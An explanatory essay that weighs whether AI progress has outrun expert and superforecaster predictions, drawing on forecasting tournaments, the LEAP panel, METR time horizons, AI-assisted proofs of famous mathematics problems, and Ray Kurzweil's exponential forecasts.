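# Whether AI progress is already faster than experts forecast, and how to judge that without good information

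## What it means for AI progress to be faster than forecast

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) give a date, level or probability for something computers cannot yet do, or for an effect they have not yet had on the world. Researchers, professional forecasters, authors and company heads make them, and governments and investors plan around them. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Three years earlier, forecasters with proven records of accuracy had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and AI specialists had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

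Results like this have led many people to say that AI is moving faster than expected. This can mean three different things. The first is that past results came before the date, or exceeded the level, that a forecaster gave as most likely. The second is that the field now advances faster than it did some years ago, regardless of what anyone predicted. The third is that today's forecasts are still too slow, even though most forecasters have already moved their dates closer.

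Results can be ahead of an old forecast even if progress hasn't sped up and current forecasts are right. In an invented example, the best AI model's score on a test with no maximum rose by 10 points a year up to the end of 2022. Anna expected a slowdown and forecast gains of 5 points a year from then on. The gains stayed at 10, so by the end of 2026 the score was 20 points above her forecast. She has since raised her forecast to 10 points a year, which will be correct if the gains stay at 10 until 2030.

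Suppose instead that the gains rose to 15 points a year in 2023, and that Boris had forecast 20. Progress sped up by half but was still slower than he forecast. He then cuts his forecast to 15, which turns out to be right for the next four years. Or suppose that the gains stayed at 10 through 2026, exactly as Clara forecast, but that she now expects a chip shortage to cut them to 5 from 2027. If the shortage never comes and the gains stay at 10, her current forecast is too low, even though all her earlier ones were right.

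The fact that forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2022 doesn't by itself show that they still do, though people often argue that it does. That conclusion follows only if forecasters don't fully correct their errors. This may well be true, but it needs its own evidence, since Anna had four years to learn from her mistake.

Judging whether progress is accelerating requires a scale on which every step is the same size, while a simple comparison of dates does not. Lewis (2026) says in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property, unlike temperature, where one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of "hotter". A gain from 40 to 50 points on a test may be a larger or smaller advance than a gain from 80 to 90. The invented example assumed that all steps were equal.

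### Who forecasts, and what they forecast

Futurists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolate long trends in computing and publish dates decades ahead. Some of their forecasts are old enough to check, though they often give a date without a probability. Surveys gather the views of many AI researchers. One of the best known, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. These researchers know the technology, but *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that a person can build a career on one type of algorithm without becoming good at judging trends across the field.

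Superforecasters, by contrast, have proven forecasting skill, but it may not extend to a technology without precedent. Most earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament of mainly geopolitical questions, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that puts the same questions to superforecasters, members of the public and 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. The panel answers new questions every month, and its organisers tie pay to accuracy.

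*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, traces one detailed path from the models of that time to AI systems that automate AI research. Readers can inspect a scenario's assumptions, but its dates are not necessarily its authors' middle estimates. Leaders of AI companies see models that outsiders haven't seen, but they also raise money on the expectation of rapid progress.

These people often forecast different kinds of things. The narrowest is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers and testers use to grade AI models. FrontierMath, for instance, consists of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days. Other forecasts are about an event, such as the Olympiad medal, or an economic effect, such as the share of American working hours in which people use AI. The broadest are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can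 do the cognitive work of an educated human.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used in products and when it measurably affects society. A forecast of one of these is little guide to the others, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. Software spreads much faster than wiring, so AI's effects may not take as long.

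Many recent forecasts use the time horizon, a measure broader than a single test but more specific than a grand concept. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and related each model's success rate to the time the people had needed. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself runs. A stricter version uses an 80% success rate, which gives the same model a shorter horizon. The measure allows forecasters to answer clear questions. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes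 the question of when a model will first succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

It can also be hard to decide whether a forecast event has happened. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven famous problems, and the expert panel has forecast when AI will solve one or substantially help to solve one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland consulted the prize rules, which require at least two years to pass after publication. For that reason alone, he put the chance for 2027 at 2%.

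On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which he had developed with the AI model Claude. A community of specialists in computer-checked proof verified it the next day. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, therefore lists the problem as mathematically solved, but the Clay Institute still lists it as "Active". The proof came early for anyone who forecast one by 2030, but the problem can't count as solved under the prize rules before late 2028.

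### Medians, percentiles and calibration

A careful forecaster gives a range of dates for an event. Someone whose 10th percentile is 2028 and whose median is 2035 thinks the event has a 10% chance of happening by 2028 and a 50% chance of happening by 2035. Progress is fast if the event happens before the median date or, in a forecast of scores, if the result is above the median score.

A group's median forecast can depend on a good deal of processing. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the October 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Each respondent had supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey's analysts fitted a smooth curve to each set of three, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average passed 50%. Half of the respondents had named years for given probabilities and half had named probabilities for given years, and the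 second way of asking produced systematically later dates. When Adamczewski pooled two versions of the question about human-level AI and took the median of the curves instead of the mean, the same answers gave a headline year 26 years later.

A single middle year also hides how much the respondents disagree. Murphy and colleagues split the total spread in their panel's forecasts into each expert's stated uncertainty, which accounted for 49%, and disagreement between experts, which accounted for 51%.

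Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happen. Checking this takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and no such forecasts exist for AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that crowd forecasting sites have strong records on short-term, well-specified questions, but that these records don't guarantee accuracy on an unprecedented event.

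For the same reason, one early result is weak evidence that progress is faster than forecast. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see half of all events arrive before her median dates, and one in ten arrive before her 10th-percentile dates. If she forecasts 20 unrelated events, the chance that at least one arrives that early is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, so someone looking for a startlingly early result will usually find one.

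A long run of early results is harder to dismiss than a single one. If ten events were unrelated, all ten would happen before a perfectly calibrated forecaster's median dates only about once in a thousand times. But events in AI are seldom unrelated. One better training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science together, so ten early results may be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

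The Olympiad medal shows how much a result can depend on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The five were no harder than problems that AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. If the organisers had replaced one of the easier problems with another as hard as the sixth, the same systems would probably have missed gold and the forecasters would have looked right. Still, events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 2.3% happen only about once in 43 times, so the result does count against the people who gave that number, though it isn't enough to judge the whole field.

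### Many definitions of AGI

Dates for AGI attract the most attention but are the hardest to compare. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI in use. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the AI companies' own definitions don't specify whether AI must match the best human, an average one or one picked at random, or whether it must do so at all tasks, most or only some. The definitions below come from Sarma and colleagues, Adamczewski, 80,000 Hours and the Forecasting Research Institute.

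| Definition | Human yardstick | Tasks | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Human level, not further specified | Most economically valuable work | None |
| High-level machine intelligence, 2023 survey | Human workers | Every task | Unaided and cheaper |
| Full automation of labour, 2023 survey | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Professionals at the 90th percentile | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
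| Cognitive equivalence | A well-educated adult | Ten domains, including reasoning and memory | None |
| Metaculus, a crowd forecasting site | Varies by test | Four tests, one of them robotic | All four |
| Transformative AI | None | None | Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution |

The 2023 survey's median date for every occupation came more than sixty years after its median date for every task. As 80,000 Hours notes, the two definitions should give similar dates, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Adamczewski found that reports of the survey quote the earlier date far more often, so readers who see "the experts' date for AGI" have usually seen only one of the two. 80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's definition both too strict, because it includes robotics, where progress lags, and too loose, because an AI could pass all four tests without being able to complete long projects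 or produce a new scientific idea.

The same system can therefore be AGI under one definition and fall short under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) starts from this point and adds that the companies' definitions have different commercial and regulatory consequences. Leaked documents described in *Pathways to AGI* show that Microsoft and OpenAI had tied their definition to a figure of $100 billion.

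Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement about dates. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates even when they share a definition. But when two forecasts use different definitions, the gap between their dates does not show who expects faster progress. A forecaster who switches definitions may also give a new date without having changed their mind.

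An ordinary reader cannot simply look up whether AI progress is faster than forecast. Old forecasts can partly be compared with outcomes, but this requires finding the exact wording of each and including those that nobody quotes because they turned out to be unremarkable. Benchmarks are a limited guide to the pace of progress because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, leading ones often reach their ceiling within two years of release and then no longer separate a good model from a better one. AI companies hold much of the best current evidence, including their unreleased models. Whether today's forecasts are too slow depends on future progress, which even the best-informed insider can only estimate.

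## The view that progress has outrun most forecasts

People who hold this view cite forecasts recorded before the outcome was clear. They say that nearly every group that has made numerical forecasts about AI since 2022, including those with the best forecasting records, has predicted too little progress or predicted it too late, and that forecasters continued to do so after learning of the earlier misses. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, makes the case most directly in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. He had also underestimated it himself, in a March 2025 article that many readers had dismissed as industry hype.

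### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons answered 172 questions. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, to see whether people with opposing views would change each other's minds. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament ended.

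By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four of these were about what AI models could do. For those four, the table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Test | What it involves | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
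| QuALITY | Questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal standard, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each of these numbers is the chance a group gave to a result at least this good, a well-calibrated forecaster's numbers would average about 50% over many questions, because high and low surprises would balance out. On four unrelated questions, her average would be as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about once in a thousand times, and as low as the experts' 24.6% about once in 25. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation of the superforecasters' record on AI. The experts' record is weak but not extraordinary, and their 43.5% on QuALITY is hardly a miss. Because the four results are related, bad luck is a somewhat more plausible explanation of both records than these odds suggest.

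Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that moved slowly. Forecasters who expect little change will do well on such questions but badly on those about AI.

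In a contest that the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021, forecasters expected modest gains on the MATH benchmark over the following year, but the actual gains were much larger.

### The expert panel

The same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. In its first surveys, Murphy and colleagues asked what score the best AI model would reach by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The median expert forecast 75%, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. According to Todd, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

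Part of that rise may come from changes to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update of June 12, 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. When an answer key is wrong, a correct solution counts as a failure, so fixing errors can raise a score even if the model hasn't improved. Scores from 2025 are therefore hard to compare with those from September 2026. Still, a model that solves 94% of the problems has clearly passed the level that the panel expected for 2030.

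AI overtook the programming forecasts sooner, though the evidence for this is weaker. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute post that announced these forecasts, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

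A reader's comment under the institute's post shows that such percentages rest on very few problems. The section had only 15, so 33% means five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, or 7%, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore solved two more than those four had together, which is real progress but less dramatic than a jump from 7% to 33% suggests.

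Revenue forecasts don't depend on anyone's choice of test problems. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even the scenario *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd now thinks his own median forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion for all the leading companies, could be too high.

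Forecasters also underestimated the share of American work that AI would assist with by the end of 2025, but they overestimated how fast that share would grow. Todd writes that most of them expected 4%, and the actual figure was 5.7%. However, the panel's organisers had shown them a starting value of 2%, taken from an early version of a study, so a forecaster who answered 4% was predicting that the share would double. Murphy and colleagues explain that the revised study put the share between 1.6% and 6.6% in November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Measured from that midpoint, the share grew by about 40%.

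Before the survey closed, one model had already passed or come close to the panel's median forecasts of the time horizon for the end of the year. From April 20 to May 11, 2026, panel members forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by year-end. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

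The record doubled in 18 days because METR published its measurement of a model that Anthropic had spent months building, not because AI became twice as good in that time. Forecasters who start from the latest published result can therefore be out of date when they answer, and a single new model can account for most of the growth they expect in a year.

### Forecasts after the early misses

Later misses are better evidence about whether current forecasts are too slow, because people who underestimated AI in 2022 could have learned from it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, is a good example because she knew the data well and had deliberately raised her forecast. On January 14, 2026, she predicted the longest 50% time horizon that AI would reach on software tasks by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The longest time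 horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend would give slightly under 20 hours. Cotra suspected that growth had recently sped up and chose 24 hours as her median, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach her median forecast. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure a time horizon that long.

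Cotra points out that the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end is barely above the estimate for the older model. METR had few long tasks, and for many of them it had guessed how long a person would take instead of measuring it. Cotra relied more on which tasks the models could do. METR's collection included 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. She also cited projects with very precise specifications, such as a working C compiler, which would have taken people weeks or months. Her January forecast still had ten months to run when she gave up on it, so her change of mind doesn't establish that the forecast was wrong.

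Todd's scorecard covers five of his formal forecasts for the panel, which he joined in August 2025. Three results were within his forecast range or on course to be. Progress on the other two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, was faster than he forecast, although his forecasts were higher than most people's. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and the score passed that before the end of 2025. He also predicted an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, which he considered on track in October.

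He gives two reasons for his errors. One is that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the older trend and the newer, faster one. Progress then followed the faster trend. This part of his error reflects acceleration, if the speed-up was real.

The other reason, which is unrelated to acceleration, is that forecasters can misread low scores on a hard test. These scores tend to grow by multiplication, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd had treated the rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who makes this mistake will expect a test to remain hard for years when a few more doublings would bring the score close to the maximum.

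Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved. Superforecasters expected less from AI than the experts did in 2022, but in the 2026 survey their median date for a model with an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, against 2030 for the experts. So forecasters do learn, though perhaps not fast enough. Even the *AI 2027* team, who expected more than almost anyone, described the latest acceleration as "very unexpected" in November 2026. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

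### Mathematics

The largest gap between forecast and outcome is in mathematics. For years the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to perform various tasks, including solving a famous open problem. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) gives the 2023 wording. The AI receives several "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and must solve one "without more input from humans". Researchers estimated when this would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

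Each task on the list drew around 250 estimates. In the combined forecast, the chance that AI could do this task reached 50% after 27 years, in about 2050. None of the other 38 tasks had a later date. The researchers expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house ten years sooner.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, for the fourth time since 2016 according to its *FAQ*. Todd reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part and that their median forecast for an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. The expected date had moved a few years later, although AI models had improved in the meantime.

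Forecast dates depend heavily on whether a survey asks for years or for probabilities. In the 2023 survey, respondents put human-level AI 17 years away when asked for years and 34 years away when asked for probabilities. If asking for years also halved the wait in mathematics, the 2024 survey would have produced a date of about 2040 by asking that way.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for fluid flow. According to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, as many as 10,000 AI agents reportedly worked on it together, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on November 20. Kontorovich (2023), in *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in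 Mathematical Reasoning*, had used this result as his example of a "holy grail" for AI. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that the big news in mid-2025, sixteen months before the Riemann proof, was an AI that could match the world's best high-school students at the Olympiad.

The Navier–Stokes solution fits the survey question more closely than the Riemann proof does. It came from a large group of AI agents, while Levent Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann proof, so a strict reader could say that proof had further input from a human. The Navier–Stokes solution arrived 28 years before the 2024 median forecast, and about 14 years early even if the forecast wait is halved.

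LEAP's experts were much less wrong, partly because they answered later and partly because their question was easier. LEAP (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public from August 18 to September 15, 2025. It asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by certain dates, so a solution that also involved human work would count. The median expert gave 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed strongly about 2040, with a quarter of them above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

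Both proofs appeared within 15 months of that survey. The median expert had given 10%, so the result counts against the panel but does not discredit it. Some of the doubt may also have been about the prize, which requires a two-year wait after publication, rather than the mathematics. A question on Metaculus (2024) also requires publication, in a peer-reviewed journal, and the AI must work independently. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030.

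Todd had given a 7% chance for the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and finding new ideas. Some gap does exist. Epoch AI also keeps a list of problems that no human has solved, and by autumn 2026 ten of the 49 had fallen, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). AI solved five alone and humans working with AI solved the other five. These are the results by importance:

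| Importance of the problem | Posed | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

A 20% success rate is far below the 94% on FrontierMath, so the same paper goes too far in concluding from the FrontierMath scores that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time. But Todd was wrong to assume that the gap would last for years. AI has solved more than just minor problems, including one from each of the two most important groups, although nine problems are too few to estimate a success rate for those groups.

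A few people did expect something like this. Todd mentions Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who made a prediction in July 2025 that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". In May 2026, a mathematician discussed an AI's disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that no earlier AI proof had come close to it in quality. He bet that progress was not about to level off, and that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could later dismiss as easier than expected. He was right within five months, as OpenAI released 372 papers with AI-generated results on October 6. Aaronson (2026) named this event "the Mathocalypse", in a piece of the same name, for its effect on his profession.

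The results surprised many mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought of one of them, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction". Brune and van Erven (2026) write in a Dutch policy draft, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, that the present pace and cost of research-level proofs would have seemed implausible only a few years ago. These reactions support the survey results, but they are weaker evidence because nobody recorded what these people expected beforehand. A website that collects reactions to surprising news will also get most of its responses from people who were surprised.

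### Which forecasts people count

Critics of this argument say that people remember beaten forecasts more readily than accurate ones, so a list of famous misses proves little. They add that people who write forecasting questions tend to choose subjects where they expect new developments.

Whether AI progress looks faster or slower than forecast can depend on which forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what its editors consider the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 4, 2026, five of its 11 predictions had been settled, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four were too optimistic about the pace of progress, including the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Someone who read only this list would conclude that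 AI progress is slower than forecast. This record and the surveys can both be correct, because loud predictions mostly come from people who expect a great deal from AI, while surveys mostly reach people who expect less.

The best reply is to look at panels whose organisers fixed the questions in advance and reported the results whatever they were. The 2022 tournament meets this standard, and its forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The same forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, which was also much in the news, so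 questions about promising new technologies don't always make progress look faster than forecast.

This answers the complaint about memory, but a subtler bias remains. An event forecast for 2030 can be counted as early in 2026, but it can't be counted as late until 2030 has passed, so any early count will contain too many fast results. This affects the Olympiad question, which asked for the year of the first gold medal. Had AI failed in 2025, the question would have stayed open and nobody would have scored it. Without that question, the superforecasters' average probability for the AI results rises from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' from 24.6% to 30%. On three unrelated questions, a well-calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters about one time in 120, and as badly as the experts about one time in eight.

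LEAP's forecasts for 2030 have the same problem. Scores on FrontierMath have already passed the level the experts expected. The experts also predicted that by 2030 self-driving cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips and AI would use 7% of the country's electricity, but nobody will be able to say for years whether those forecasts were too high. The forecasts for the end of 2025 and 2026 are a fairer test because they are already due or nearly due. The known results on programming, revenue and the time horizon were all either above the panel's medians or close to them well before the deadline, and only the figure for AI at work is ambiguous.

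Fixing questions in advance also doesn't remove bias in the organisers' choice of questions. A benchmark is worth asking about only while models still score badly on it, and AI companies work hard to raise those scores. Not every forecast of this kind was too low. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, the final estimate from 22 forecasters was 42.4%, and the result was 40%. These forecasters could revise their answers as new models appeared, so they had an easier task than a panel that answered once, months or years ahead.

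Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and he thinks they were right.

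## The view that progress is on schedule: Kurzweil and AI 2027

Some forecasters say AI has arrived roughly when they expected. They extrapolated exponential trends, and they think the results surprised only people who expected slower progress. Kurzweil has held this view longest. Since 1999, he has forecast human-level AI by 2029. By his account, most specialists at the time thought it would take a century. *AI 2027* is much more recent, but it includes enough numbers for readers to check its scenario against events every few months.

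If they are right, AI progress beat the forecasts of recent years because the forecasters were too cautious, and a better method was available all along. A few accurate dates don't establish this. The method deserves credit only if its users got most of their forecasts right, and for roughly the reasons they gave.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people expect too little change because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so they assume the next few years will bring only as much change as the past few. He argues that the pace rises because engineers use each generation of tools to design the next, as when they design new computers on existing ones.

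Any single technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off near its physical limits, which gives an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil argues that researchers look harder for a replacement as the limit approaches, and that the replacement then begins its own S-curve. Together, he says, the S-curves form one long exponential. He counts five technologies in computing since the US census of 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last of these. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

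His main evidence is a plot of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines built during the twentieth century. The number doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He concluded that the growth rate was increasing.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil derives this pattern from a few assumptions. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, so V = c₁W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, so dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), is ordinary exponential growth.

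Kurzweil then adds N, the amount the world spends on computing, which also grows exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). More machines produce more knowledge, so dW/dt becomes c₂NV. The solution is W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)], an exponential inside another exponential, so knowledge and computing power grow by a larger percentage each year.

Most of this depends on the assumption that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know. If discoveries instead get harder, so that the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to only the square root of computing power, then with constant spending, knowledge grows roughly as the square of time, far slower than an exponential. With exponentially growing spending, knowledge grows exponentially rather than double exponentially. Kurzweil's equations follow from his assumptions, but whether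 returns diminish is an empirical question.

In *Futurist predictions*, Dan Luu thinks Kurzweil paid too much attention to the shape of his curves and too little to the engineering behind them. In Luu's account, Kurzweil fitted one curve to a series of silicon chips plus one much older data point, which made the line bend upwards. Chip engineers at the time generally expected the fastest growth to be temporary, and universities already taught this to undergraduates.

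### Which of his dates have come due

Kurzweil turned the curve into dates by estimating the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The dates are not very sensitive to this estimate. In 2005 he wrote that simulating every neuron in detail might take 10¹⁹ calculations per second. Under the formula he had fitted to the data, the higher figure delays the date when $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing from 2023 to about 2031.

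These are some of his best-known dates:

| Prediction | Kurzweil's date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the world chess champion | By 1998 | Happened in 1997 |
| Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | By 2011 | Did not happen |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain | About 2023 | Late |
| AI reaches human level | By 2029 | Not yet due |
| The singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |
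| $1,000 buys the computing power of all human brains | About 2049 | Not yet due |

How late the hardware is depends on which machine is used for comparison. Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 a computer with the power of a human brain would cost about $6,000. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a post on a personal blog, compares this with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion calculations per second. The desktop fell short by a factor of about 1,800, or eleven years of growth at one doubling a year.

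However, a complete desktop computer is an expensive way to buy computing power, and Kurzweil himself counts the best chips. In remarks collected on a web page titled *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that the computing power available for a fixed sum rose 75 quadrillion-fold between a 1939 machine and a recent Nvidia chip. His 2005 formula implies about a 230 quadrillion-fold rise by 2023. By this measure, hardware is one or two years behind his curve, or somewhat more if the chip is newer than 2023.

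His forecast for life expectancy did much worse. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual annual gain at the time was 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016, 15 years after the forecast, Kurzweil had postponed the date when annual gains would exceed a year by 18 years, to 2029.

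Kurzweil still forecasts human-level AI for 2029, a date that was 30 years away when he made the forecast and is now about three. His forecast therefore doesn't fit the comparison that the economist John Quiggin (2026) makes in *The Singularity has been postponed* between superhuman AI and fusion power, which has always seemed to be 20 years away. Kurzweil recalls that Stanford held a conference to discuss his forecast and that the experts there expected AI to take 100 years. He puts the attendance at 1,000 in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* and at several hundred elsewhere. The 100-year figure also comes from his memory, so it is weaker evidence of what experts believed than a survey from the time would be.

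### What would count as beating him

Kurzweil has described the 2029 milestone in several ways, one of which is a bet. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie reports that Kurzweil has bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that an AI will be able to pass as human by 2029. This is a version of the Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and try to tell it from a person. A chatbot that fools people in a short, casual conversation might fail under hours of questioning by experts trying to expose it, so a report that an AI has "passed the Turing test" settles the bet only if the test followed the bet's rules.

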